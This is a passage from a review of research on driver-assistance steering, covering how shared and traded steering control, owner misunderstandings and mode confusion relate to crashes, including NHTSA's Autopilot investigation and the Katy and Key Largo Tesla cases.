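Conflict in these experiments arose by accident, when one side missed something or the driver was startled. Izadi and Ghasemi (2022) produced it deliberately in *Quantifying the performance of an adaptive haptic shared control paradigm*. In their study, 27 people drove a simulator past ten obstacles per run, with about three seconds to avoid each one. According to Izadi (2022), in *Towards Explainable Robots*, an arrow on the screen showed drivers which side to pass on, and at six of the ten obstacles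 the automation steered for the other side. Drivers were also told on the screen to grip the wheel firmly or loosely.

The experiment compared three settings. In the yielding setting, the automation gave way to the driver, and in the insistent setting, it kept to its own path. The adaptive setting gave way when the driver gripped the wheel firmly and took over when the grip was loose. When the driver and the automation disagreed and the driver's grip was loose, the peak opposing torque was nearly twice as high with the insistent setting as with the yielding one, and the adaptive setting fell in between. Izadi concludes that the adaptive setting performed best overall at resolving conflicts while keeping the vehicle safe.

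The adaptive setting had two advantages in the experiment that it would not have on a road. The researchers programmed in which side each driver was supposed to choose, so the system did not have to infer it. They also told drivers how hard to grip the wheel, so a firm grip meant that the driver was supposed to be in charge. But the startled drivers in the German experiments gripped the wheel firmly too. A system that treated a firm grip as a sign of confidence would yield to them when they most needed its help.

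The experiment separates conflict from confusion about roles. The researchers had told drivers that the automation might choose another path and that they might then feel the wheel resist. Large opposing torques still arose, even though the drivers knew which way to go and why the wheel was pushing back.

### Which collisions came from confusion about roles?

Most of the collisions in these experiments can be explained without role confusion. The 29 collisions under weak guidance came from opposing forces, and a motor that was too weak may have contributed. Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues had told those drivers that the automation would always switch on and help, and a dashboard message confirmed that it was on. Most of the drivers probably resisted because the wheel jerked in their hands, before they thought about whose job it was to steer.

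The seven drivers with strong guidance who ended up in oncoming traffic made the right decision but could not carry it out. They said they knew that the car was wrong. The researchers suggest that startle and confusion slowed them down, but a driver can be confused about what is happening and still know that she should steer. Slow reactions account for the false alarms at 100 kilometres per hour, where hardly anyone could have reacted in time.

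The collisions with invisible obstacles are harder to classify. A driver who sees a clear road and feels the wheel turn towards the verge has good reason to resist, especially if she is legally responsible for where the car goes, and in a false alarm she would be right to. Resisting led to a collision here because the automation had information she lacked and could signal only that it was turning, not why. However, the participants knew that some obstacles were invisible and that the automation might steer around them. Some may have forgotten this, or not believed that the push was one of those occasions, which would be a mistake about roles, but nobody asked them whether they had.

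Role confusion is most plausible in the cases where the automation did nothing. In the one-second experiment, the motor never switched on in those cases, so all three groups had an ordinary steering wheel. Any real difference between the groups must have come from what the drivers had learned to expect. Drivers in the full-automation group said they had relied on the automation and reacted very late or not at all. Like the Volvo employees who hit the rubbish bag, they believed that avoiding the obstacle was the car's job. But the researchers had encouraged that belief by promising that the automation would always help.

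The companion experiment provides weaker evidence of the same mistake under shared control. When the automation missed an obstacle, drivers sharing the steering began to swerve 9.7 metres before it, compared with 12.1 metres when both driver and automation could detect it. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues suspect that drivers expected the automation to handle the obstacle. Drivers had four seconds to respond and hit only 2 of 66 obstacles, so the delay seldom mattered, but it could have caused a collision if they had had only one second.

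Newer work has not separated these causes. In George and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the automation was always wrong, so drivers never had to decide whether to believe it. The middle row of the Michigan results is still the best hint available. After eight successful interventions, 2 of 8 drivers hit the obstacle if they were used to weak guidance, 4 of 8 if they were used to strong guidance, and 6 of 8 if the car had always taken over completely. Abbink would predict that order if drivers who contribute more to the steering are less inclined to leave it to the car, but with eight drivers per group it could easily be due to chance.

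## Do owners know how their car's steering assistance behaves?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers explained the automation to drivers shortly before they used it. Car owners have to learn about it from the dealer, the manual, the dashboard or the way the car drives, and some do not know what equipment they have. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 American owners whose cars, according to a published catalogue, came with both adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance as standard. Of these owners, 17.1 per cent said their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4 per cent said it had no lane keeping, so they may not understand why the wheel pushes against their hands.

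### How four systems responded to steering

*Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports the IIHS survey that showed people a pickup and trailer on the lane line. Between August 2023 and March 2024, the researchers questioned 1,260 Americans who used the systems in their own cars. About 315 owned a Tesla, with similar numbers of GM, Ford and Nissan owners. IIHS had already tested the four brands' systems by steering gently from one side of the lane to the other.

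| System | Lane centering when the driver steers within the lane | Hands-free driving |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | Switches off | No |
| GM Super Cruise | Switches off, and can return once the driver has steered back to the centre | On some roads |
| Ford BlueCruise | Stays on | On some roads |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Stays on | No |

Ford and Nissan drivers could steer together with the car, while in Tesla and GM cars either the driver or the car steered at any given time. In all four, pressing the accelerator overrode the system only until the driver released the pedal, but pressing the brake switched off all the assistance until the driver turned it on again.

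Assistance that stays on can still be hard to steer against. Mueller and colleagues note that some systems resist so strongly that owners complain of the car fighting them. Some carmakers have responded with a motor that resists firmly at first, then gives way quickly as the driver keeps turning. The survey did not examine how these differences in torque affect owners.

The ratings in IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*, which cover cars from 2021 to 2024, are consistent with this. They rate cooperative steering good in Ford's BlueCruise and the Nissan Ariya's version of ProPILOT Assist, and poor in GM's Super Cruise. Carmakers can change how the steering behaves with a software update, so the table describes the cars these owners were driving and may not apply to newer ones.

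### Most owners thought the assistance stayed on

The researchers showed owners a video of a car moving gently from side to side within its lane and asked how their own system would respond if they steered like that. In all four groups, most said it would stay on. Fewer thought it would switch off and come back on by itself, and only a small minority thought it would switch off completely. So most Ford and Nissan owners were right, and most Tesla and GM owners were wrong.

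The Ford and Nissan owners may not have learned this from their cars, though. Ford owners did somewhat better than the rest, but the four groups gave similar answers overall, so the car's actual behaviour seems to have had little influence on what its owner believed. Many of those who were right may have made a common assumption that happened to match their car. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the assumption comes from other safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, which stay on when the driver steers. They conclude that cooperative steering is the more intuitive design.

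Most Tesla and GM owners did not know that a driver who takes the wheel is steering alone. This also weakens an argument for traded steering, whose supporters say that switching lane centering off avoids mode confusion because the driver then knows she has no assistance.

Their mistake could matter in ordinary driving. The woman who moved over for a truck relaxed her grip afterwards, and her car drifted back to the centre of the lane. A Super Cruise owner who expects the same would be wrong, because her lane centering stays off until she has steered back to the centre herself. At 86 kilometres per hour, 30 centimetres from the lane line and pointing 1 degree towards it, her car would reach the line in about 0.7 seconds. The lack of any push against her hands might warn her, but only if she knows to expect one.

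Owners were also confused about whether they could let go of the wheel. Tesla's and Nissan's systems required hands on the wheel, but 45 per cent of Tesla owners and 38 per cent of Nissan owners thought they could drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer. GM's and Ford's systems did allow this, and the feature was heavily advertised, yet 59 per cent of GM owners and 46 per cent of Ford owners thought their systems were not designed for it. Tesla owners were therefore more likely than GM owners to believe they could let go for that long.

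Owners in general may be more confused than these figures suggest, because the survey included only owners who could read their own displays. To take part, people had to look at a picture of a dashboard and find the set speed, the sign that the car had detected a vehicle ahead, and the sign that it was helping to steer. The survey excluded 1,491 people who failed this task, the same number as passed all the entry checks. Some of those who failed may never have used such a system.

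### What owners said they would do

Owners then watched three videos of their own make of car driving in the left lane with the system on. In the first, the road was empty. In the second, the car passed a pickup whose trailer was on the lane line. In the third, the pickup and trailer swerved in and out of their lane several times before settling on the line. The researchers asked owners how many hands they would have on the wheel. The table gives the percentage who answered "none".

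| Owners | Empty road | Pickup on the lane line | Pickup swerving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla (lane centering switches off) | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| GM (switches off) | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Ford (stays on) | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| Nissan (stays on) | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Mueller and colleagues adjusted the comparison for how often people usually drove hands-free. The kind of system made no reliable difference to whether owners said they would have no hands on the wheel on the empty road. Owners of cooperative systems were 40 per cent less likely than the others to say they would when the pickup was on the line, and 48 per cent less likely when it was swerving. Mueller called these "sizable differences" in the IIHS announcement.

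The differences are sizable in relative terms, but few people in any group said they would let go. With the pickup present, between 8 and 11 per cent of Tesla and GM owners said they would, compared with between 3 and 7 per cent of Ford and Nissan owners. The estimates are also imprecise, as the data are compatible with a reduction of 9 to 61 per cent in the second scene and 22 to 67 per cent in the third.

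Hands-free capability does not explain the difference, because each type of steering included one system that allowed hands-free driving and one that did not. Ford owners were less likely than GM owners to say they would let go of the wheel near the pickup, and Nissan owners were less likely than Tesla owners. However, Nissan owners were already the least likely to let go on an empty road. When the pickup appeared, more people in every group said they would have both hands on the wheel, but the share who would let go fell noticeably only among Ford owners.

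The answers about steering also raise doubts. After a similar adjustment, owners of cooperative systems were 26 to 36 per cent more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane, depending on the scene. But the researchers also asked what people would do without the system. With the pickup on the line, about the same share of Ford owners said they would move over with the system on (39 per cent) as with it off (40 per cent). Among Tesla owners, the share fell from 46 per cent with the system off to 27 per cent with it on, and among Nissan owners it fell just as far, from 56 to 37 per cent. If cooperative steering kept people willing to steer, Nissan owners should have answered more like Ford owners. This comparison is rough because the two questions did not offer exactly the same choices.

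There are several other reasons not to conclude that cooperative steering made owners more careful:

- The survey recorded intentions. People watching a video at home know what a careful driver would answer, and in the two scenes with the pickup, more than 70 per cent of every group said they would have both hands on the wheel. Yet about three quarters of the whole sample admitted to driving with both hands off at least sometimes.
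- Owners chose their cars. People who like to steer may prefer some makes over others. The adjustments remove part of this problem, but they could also hide part of a real effect, since a car's design may shape its owner's habits.
- Only two makes represented each kind of steering. Any other difference between them, such as how they monitor drivers or advertise the system, could look like an effect of cooperative steering.

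Beliefs about the steering can't easily explain the difference either, because most owners in every group believed the same thing. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the influence is largely implicit. A Ford owner may be used to moving the wheel without consequences and a Tesla owner to leaving it alone, even if neither could describe how the system responds to steering. This is plausible, but the researchers compared owners by the system they had, not by what they believed about it. The survey therefore can't show whether owners who think steering will switch off the assistance are less willing to steer.

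### Does steering switch off the cruise control too?

A driver who overrides the steering may also misjudge what happens to her speed. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, asked 838 people, mostly in the United States and Britain, to imagine driving a Level 2 car and say whether the driver or the car would mainly be steering and controlling the speed after the driver braked, turned the wheel or accelerated. The researchers compared the answers with the owner's manuals of nine brands. Only 284 respondents had used lane keeping, so the survey mainly shows what people expect before they have much experience.

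| What the driver did | Said the driver would then be steering | Said the driver would then control the speed | What the nine brands' cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braked | 77% | 87% | All stopped cruise control, and five stopped steering assistance |
| Turned the wheel | 94% | 46% | None stopped cruise control, and five stopped steering assistance |
| Accelerated | 44% | 86% | About half kept cruise control on |

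The clearest mistake was about who controls the speed after the driver overrides the steering. Nearly half the respondents thought the driver did, but cruise control kept running in all nine brands. This supports the idea that people lose track of what is still automated when an override stops only one function. Fewer than 3 per cent of answers were "I don't know", so most respondents who were wrong reported no doubt.

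The opposite mistake was less common but possibly more dangerous. 23 per cent expected the car to be steering after they braked. In the five brands that stop steering assistance at that point, a driver who acted on this belief would let go of the wheel and leave the car unsteered.

It is harder to tell which respondents were wrong about who steers after the driver turns the wheel. Almost everyone said the driver would be steering, although four of the nine brands kept the assistance on. But the question asked who was *mainly* steering, and respondents could choose only the driver or the car, not both. Kim and colleagues point out that Tesla's system did all the steering until the driver overruled it, then switched off, while the other systems had limited authority and only assisted. A driver whose car adds a weak push is still mainly steering, so "the driver" could be the right answer for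 either kind of car. The survey is therefore a good test of whether people know what switches off, but a poor test of whether they understand shared control.

### Mistakes on the road

Banks and colleagues filmed twelve people as they each drove a Tesla Model S for about 40 minutes on public roads in Warwickshire, England. All had used driver assistance before. They received a short introduction to Autopilot and a reminder that they were responsible for the car in every mode, and a safety driver sat next to them. Four of the twelve made five mode errors in total, each time thinking that Autopilot was on when it was off.

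One of these drivers wanted to see whether Autopilot would take an exit. The driver indicated and held both hands just off the wheel, ready to intervene, but a slight touch had already switched Autopilot off, so for a short time nobody was steering. When the car missed the exit, the driver took the wheel and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it", apparently still unaware that Autopilot had been off.

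De Winter worries that a driver using haptic shared control may be unable to feel whether the system is on. The same thing happened here with traded steering, partly because the threshold for switching it off was low. Other drivers failed to turn Autopilot on properly or misread the display.

Eleven of the twelve also took their hands off the wheel for more than a minute at least once. One of them missed a visual warning, then seemed confused by the warning sound, and put both hands back after 77 seconds only because the safety driver said so. The researchers were also studying how people hand over the driving and take it back, so these drives had more changes of control than a normal trip, and therefore more opportunities for mode errors.

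Drivers make such errors in cars other than Teslas too. Wilson and colleagues (2020) observed 21 drivers using a partially automated car on a public highway, and many switched the automation off by accident. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, report that these drivers often noticed a change of mode from the car's speed rather than the display. Some realised that the system was off only when the car failed to slow down. The car also made a sound when the display changed, but drivers could miss both. The accidental switch-offs happened early in the drives, which suggests that practice helps.

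Owners report few problems of this kind. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, by Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, describes an online survey of people who drive Level 2 cars. Respondents strongly agreed that they always knew when partial automation was on, with an average score of 4.42 out of 5. Experience may explain this, but drivers who never noticed that their system had switched off would also agree.

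### Sharing control or competing for it

The best evidence that shared steering can confuse drivers about their role comes from interviews. Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Who's in charge?*, had 20 people drive a Volvo around the San Francisco Bay Area for about 90 minutes each in 2019. The car offered a Level 2 system, which required hands on the wheel, and what appeared to be a Level 4 system, which drives by itself in certain conditions without driver supervision. The second system locked the steering wheel in heavy traffic and let the driver watch videos. In fact, a hidden driver in the back seat was controlling the car, a technique researchers call Wizard of Oz.

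The researchers had explained beforehand that drivers were responsible with the Level 2 system but not with the Level 4 system. Yet in interviews afterwards, only two of the 20 drivers said they had felt that way.

That figure mostly reflects a harmless mistake. Most drivers felt responsible in both modes, including the one in which they could have relaxed, and watching the road unnecessarily endangers no one. The researchers counted only two reasons for feeling less responsible at Level 2, each given by one driver. One was that the car was steering, accelerating and braking, and the other was that it did this so well that it needed no help.

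Drivers' comments about the Level 2 system are more worrying. Many felt that they were sharing control with the car, and some felt they were competing with it. They took the steering support as a sign that the car wanted to take over and that they could disengage. They found it difficult to tell how much of the driving was left for them. These drivers had just heard the rules, yet their confusion was very close to what critics of shared control predict.

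However, the study did not include a Level 2 system with traded steering, so it cannot show that sharing caused more uncertainty than trading would have. Uncertainty remained even when drivers gave up control completely. When the wheel locked, most understood that the car was driving, but many still felt responsible because they had switched the system on and could switch it off. The interviews covered only a first drive and do not show whether drivers who felt unsure steered worse.

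### Two sets of rules in one car

Petermeijer's proposal to trade control on simple roads and share it on difficult ones would give drivers two roles to tell apart. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) studied a somewhat similar car. Sixteen people who already used adaptive cruise control drove it near Gothenburg for about 45 minutes each. With Volvo's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, they had to keep their hands on the wheel and supervise. On some stretches they could switch to a Level 3 system, again simulated by a hidden driver, and stop doing both until the car asked them to take over.

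Half of the drivers confused the two modes or were unsure which was active, for a total of 25 cases. The researchers attributed 24 of these to drivers not understanding how the systems differed. Some drivers kept holding the wheel and watching the road at Level 3, as if the car were only assisting them. Others let go of the wheel with Pilot Assist. One of them complained that it was unclear "when it wants to help me and when I should be in control".

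Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson redesigned the display to explain the driver's responsibilities more clearly, but mode confusion was no less common with the new version. Each person drove with both displays, and the researchers counted 10 cases of confusion with the old one and 15 with the new one. The study was too small to show that the new display was worse. The researchers attribute the confusion to beliefs that drivers brought with them from the media and from their own cars.

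Kim and colleagues give more detail about what drivers did in what appear to be the same drives. Five drivers took their hands off the wheel a total of 11 times while using Pilot Assist. In two of these cases, the driver's hands hovered near the wheel, as if to test what the car would do. Three drivers kept their hands on the wheel at Level 3, which was unnecessary but harmless. Another three were unsure which mode they were in after the car had asked them to take over. Two of them expected the car to return to Pilot Assist, which they had been using before, but they were driving manually.

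Two drivers misunderstood the request to take over. They had to press buttons on the steering wheel, but they only adjusted their hands on it because they thought the car was telling them to hold the wheel properly, as Pilot Assist does. Many people might do the same. In the earlier survey of expectations, Kim and colleagues asked how people would take back control after such a request, and let them choose several answers. The most popular answer was putting their hands on the wheel, which 73 per cent chose. Only 34 per cent chose pressing a button.

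### Are the errors more common when steering is shared?

None of these studies compared shared and traded steering in otherwise similar cars. Four of the 12 Tesla drivers made mode errors, compared with eight of the 16 Volvo drivers near Gothenburg. This doesn't show that sharing is more confusing, because the Volvo had an extra mode and the researchers in that study counted a wider range of behaviour as mode confusion, including holding the wheel unnecessarily.

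In the Tesla, a slight touch of the wheel could switch off the steering assistance without the driver noticing. Pilot Assist shared the steering with the driver and stayed on when the driver steered, so this error could not happen. But braking or holding down the accelerator could switch it off, and three people did this by accident, six times in total. They eventually saw on the display that it was off, but did not understand why.

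The owner survey also supports shared control, because owners commonly assume that lane centering stays on, which is true of cooperative systems and false of the others. Defenders of shared control therefore have the better case on mode confusion. The evidence on role confusion is less favourable to them. Drivers in both Volvo studies said they were unsure how much of the driving was theirs, and nobody has asked comparable drivers the same questions about a car that trades steering control with the driver instead of sharing it.

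### Did false beliefs change what drivers did?

The Tesla driver at the exit left the wheel of a moving car untouched, believing the automation was on when it was off. The drivers in Wilson and colleagues' study who waited for a car to slow down made the same mistake. In both cases, the mistake was not about how the driver and the system divided the work.

It is less certain that mistaken beliefs about roles changed what drivers did. The drivers who let go of the wheel with Pilot Assist may have thought it did not need them, but they may also have been testing it or have mistaken it for the Level 3 system. Novakazi and colleagues report two further cases in which drivers repeatedly tried to override the steering because they did not understand how much of the driving the automation would do. This resembles the error critics expect, in which a driver unsure of her role works against the system.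 But the researchers do not specify which system was on, and if it was the Level 3 system, the drivers were trying to override automation meant to steer without them.

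## Have drivers crashed because they misjudged who was in control?

Some drivers have probably crashed because they thought their car was steering when it was not. The best evidence comes from 111 crashes in which Tesla drivers apparently switched off the steering assistance by accident. Investigators know what these drivers did with the wheel but can only infer what they believed.

### The regulator's analysis of 956 crashes

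The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated Tesla's Autopilot from August 2021 to April 2024. Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages speed and distance, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) classifies 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use.

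| NHTSA's classification | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver's steering inadvertently ended Autosteer | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or the crash was unrelated | 81 | 7 |
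| The car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, draws its conclusions from the 467 crashes in the top three rows and leaves out the other 489.

The quality of the evidence varies. For the 446 crashes up to August 2022, investigators studied onboard video, computer logs and event data recorders, which store a car's speed and pedal positions around a crash. For the 510 crashes from the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video or logs for only some of them. The earlier set includes 55 accidental overrides and the later set 56. Tesla had an interest in showing that drivers had overridden its system, but the earlier 55 cases depend less on its accounts.

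These crashes were mostly mild. Nobody died in any of the 111, and NHTSA counted one injury in the earlier 55.

### From a pull on the wheel to a road departure

According to NHTSA's files, these drivers cancelled Autosteer but left the cruise control on. A driver could push or pull the wheel hard enough to override Autosteer, after which the car drifted out of its lane. A driver could also cancel it with a series of intermittent steering inputs that changed the car's direction, and the car then generally ran off the road without hitting another vehicle first.

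Some drivers in Wilson and colleagues' study were alerted when they noticed the car failing to slow down. Here the cruise control stayed on, so a driver would not have had that cue.

She would also have had little time. In 43 of the earlier 55 crashes, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver's torque overrode Autopilot. Even a very small steering error can take a car out of its lane in that time. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is travelling at 110 kilometres per hour in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide, pointing 1 degree away from the lane's direction. After five seconds it has moved about 2.7 metres sideways, and one side is almost 1.8 metres beyond the lane line. If the same car goes straight on at a bend with a radius of 800 metres, it reaches the line in about 1.2 seconds.

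Drivers may have pulled too hard on the wheel because the car required them to touch it. According to *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, a post on Marquette University Law School's faculty blog, Tesla relied for years on steering-wheel torque to detect whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. Drivers therefore had to apply some torque to silence a reminder, but too much would switch off Autosteer. A driver who leaned on the wheel while reaching for something could also switch it off by accident. Both explanations are inferences, as NHTSA does not report why the drivers applied the torque or how much it took to switch off Autosteer.

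### Mode confusion or inattention?

A driver who knows that Autosteer is off will normally steer, so the number of cars that left the road within seconds suggests that their drivers didn't know, which would be mode confusion. But a driver who is reading a message may nudge the wheel and crash before forming any belief about Autosteer, and a driver who has fallen asleep isn't mistaken about whether it is on. Others may have noticed the drift at once but reacted too late, or pulled the wheel in alarm and steered off the road themselves.

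NHTSA says only that the drivers "may have inadvertently or unknowingly" deactivated Autosteer. It considers the key contributor to be driver disengagement, meaning that drivers were not sufficiently involved in the driving, combined with Autopilot's design. Disengagement in this sense is closer to inattention than to confusion.

The two could also have worked together, as they may have in the Volvo test-track experiment. To separate them, investigators would need to know where each driver was looking. If a driver watched the car cross the lane line and did nothing, she probably expected it to correct itself. If she was looking at her lap, her belief about Autosteer may have made no difference in those last seconds, though it may have been why she looked down.

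The drivers and their cars were taking turns steering rather than sharing control, whatever the drivers believed. With cooperative steering, the same nudge would have left lane centering on, and the motor would have pushed the car back towards the middle of the lane. The 111 crashes are therefore stronger evidence against steering assistance that switches off when the driver nudges the wheel than against shared control. They don't show that cooperative steering is safer overall, because drivers who trust it to stay on might look away for longer.

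### How Autopilot differed from other systems

NHTSA also asked twelve other manufacturers about their Level 2 systems and test-drove some of the cars. Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, and Autosteer switched off if she did adjust it. The other systems the agency tested let the driver steer, suspending lane centering while she did and then restoring it automatically.

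By NHTSA's description, the other systems also traded control, but resumed steering automatically. IIHS tests found that Ford's and Nissan's lane centering stayed on throughout an override, so NHTSA may have tested different cars or software, or used "suspending" loosely. NHTSA compared two ways of handling an override, which doesn't isolate the effect of sharing control.

According to NHTSA, Autopilot's design can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, much as Mueller and colleagues suggested after their survey. If the wheel resists a driver's steering and then suddenly releases, she may also turn it further than she meant to, because she is still pushing. NHTSA does not report whether this contributed to any of the crashes.

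NHTSA concluded that Autopilot inspired more confidence than its rivals because it had higher control authority and was easier to switch on, while its checks on the driver were weak. The agency gave no figure for that authority. It also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control, while other makers use words such as "assist" or "team". If the name has that effect, a driver could misunderstand her role before starting the car. Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023, partly to reduce mode confusion.

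NHTSA's comparison of how the systems behaved gives reason to expect fewer run-off-road crashes after accidental overrides with the other makes' designs. But NHTSA didn't count those crashes among drivers of other makes, so it didn't measure the difference.

### Obstacles that drivers could have seen

The 211 frontal crashes were far more serious, killing 14 people. In 109 of them, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 where it would have been visible for at least ten. Investigators knew how the driver had responded in 135 of the 211 crashes. In 82 per cent of those, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash, and in 78 per cent the driver did not steer or steered less than a second before it.

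One of the fatal crashes happened in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, when a Tesla Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

Many of the drivers in such crashes had their hands on the wheel. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), from an earlier stage of the investigation, covers 16 crashes into emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. Where video was available, drivers could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds. In the 11 crashes where the car recorded enough data to show what the driver did, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel before the impact, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before it. In a broader set of 43 crashes with detailed logs, 37 drivers had their hands on the wheel in the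 last second, although some may have only just grabbed it.

These drivers resemble the Volvo employees who held the wheel and still hit the object. In 2024, NHTSA attributed such crashes to a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. A driver is confused about her role if she expects the car to stop for a fire engine when it may not.

The crash data don't show whether a driver saw a fire engine and expected the car to brake, or never saw it, since the driver doesn't brake in either case. Victor and Tivesten could tell these cases apart because they had filmed their drivers' eyes and interviewed them afterwards. NHTSA relied on logs, vehicle tests, some video and the judgement of human-factors specialists, which together are good evidence that drivers weren't responding but weaker evidence of why. In the 16 crashes at emergency and roadworks scenes,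 Autopilot gave up control on average less than a second before the first impact, too late to correct a driver's false expectation.

### Overriding with the accelerator

Drivers can also override automation with the accelerator. They then control the speed while the car may keep steering, the reverse of what happened in the 111 road departures. The driver may not know that control is split this way.

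A crash in Katy, Texas, shows how hard it can be to describe who was in control. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. The driver said the car had been driving itself. It had Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can make turns as well as follow lanes but is still a Level 2 system.

In its preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board confirms that the driver had engaged the system, but says he overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) on a street with a 30 mph (48 km/h) limit.

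The NTSB does not say that the whole system was off, though news coverage can give that impression. The Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), for example, contrasts the driver's statement that the system was on with the finding that he "had actually overridden that feature". Marquette University Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* (2026) argues that "overridden" is probably at least somewhat misleading, because pressing the accelerator in Autopilot overrides the cruise control but leaves Autosteer on. Its author is not certain that Full Self-Driving works the same way. *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash*, from the trade site Electrek, says that it does, and that the car continues to steer and navigate while the driver's foot controls the speed.

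FOX 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident* describes more detailed allegations from court records. According to the records, the car had signalled and begun to turn left when the driver pressed the accelerator. The steering wheel then started turning right, and the car headed towards the house, reaching 73 miles per hour (117 kilometres per hour).

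It is unclear from these accounts whether the driver or the automation turned the wheel to the right. If the driver did, he may also have ended the automatic steering; otherwise, the car was still steering while he controlled its speed. Until investigators determine which happened, no one can say how the driver and the automation were sharing control when the car left the road.

It is also unknown who the driver believed was in control. According to the court records, he told first responders that he had passed out. Electrek reports that investigators found no mechanical failure and no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and that nobody touched the brake in the last minute. Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter and allege that he overrode the speed on purpose. He had not entered a plea by mid-July, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to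 100% before hitting house* (2026). A pedal sensor measures only how far a driver pressed the pedal, so it can't show why the driver pressed it or what they expected the steering to do.

As of its 15 July 2026 report, the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause, and NHTSA had opened its own investigation. The crash is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that role confusion kills people. It does show that a driver can override a system that is still on, and that the two descriptions can give very different impressions of who was driving.

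### The crash at Key Largo

Courts have examined another accelerator override in much more detail, in the lawsuit *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, a man was driving home in a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, a rural road with one lane in each direction. He had switched on Autopilot, which limited its cruise control to 45 miles per hour (72 km/h) on that kind of road, but he was pressing the accelerator and driving at about 62 miles per hour (100 km/h). He dropped his phone during a call and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at the junction where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside the Tahoe, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

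In its ruling before the trial, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* states that the driver's acceleration temporarily lifted the cruise control's speed restriction but left certain Autopilot features working. The two sides disagreed about which ones:

- Both accepted that Autopilot remained engaged while the driver pressed the accelerator, according to a footnote by the judge that appears in CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Denies Tesla Motion For Summary Judgement In Wrongful Death Suit* (2025). Tesla argued that accelerating past the set speed disabled some features, particularly emergency braking.
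- Marquette University Law School summarises the trial evidence differently. On its account, Autosteer, automatic emergency braking and the collision warning all remained active.
- U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), a brief from business groups that support Tesla, states that the driver "overrode every safety feature" of the car.

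Lawyers naturally describe an override in whatever way helps their side. But if they could still disagree after years of litigation, with the car's data and expert witnesses, an ordinary driver would have had little chance of working out the answer while driving.

The driver may have misjudged what the car would do. According to CleanTechnica, the plaintiffs' lawyers submitted extensive information from him to show that he was only dimly aware of what Autopilot could and could not do. If he thought the car would stop at the end of the road while he was pressing the accelerator, he was wrong about whose job it was to stop, and this mistake may be why he felt able to bend down.

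Ordinary distraction is a simpler explanation, since people also look for dropped phones in cars with no automation. Autopilot disabled itself when a driver ignored its warnings to pay attention, and it had done this to him 23 times in the three months he had owned the car, including once on the same journey. Each time, he could restore it by putting the car in park and then back into drive. He almost certainly knew that Tesla wanted him to watch the road, but he could still have believed that the car would save him if he didn't, as some of the Volvo employees did after their training. The undisputed facts establish that he was inattentive. It is plausible that he also held a false belief about the car, but the evidence for this depends on what he said after the crash, when the victims' side had reason to sue him too.

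### What the jury decided

In August 2025, a Miami jury found the driver 67 per cent at fault and Tesla 33 per cent, and awarded $243 million against the company. Of this, $200 million was punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than to compensate the victims.

The verdict does not establish that confusion about control caused the crash. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the plaintiffs alleged three design defects: the car let drivers use Autopilot on roads for which Tesla had not designed it, had no camera to check that drivers were paying attention, and did not brake automatically for hazards outside its lane. None of these concerns how pressing the accelerator changes which tasks the driver and the car each handle. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate, which is closer to role confusion, but a jury can find a warning inadequate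 without deciding what this driver believed.

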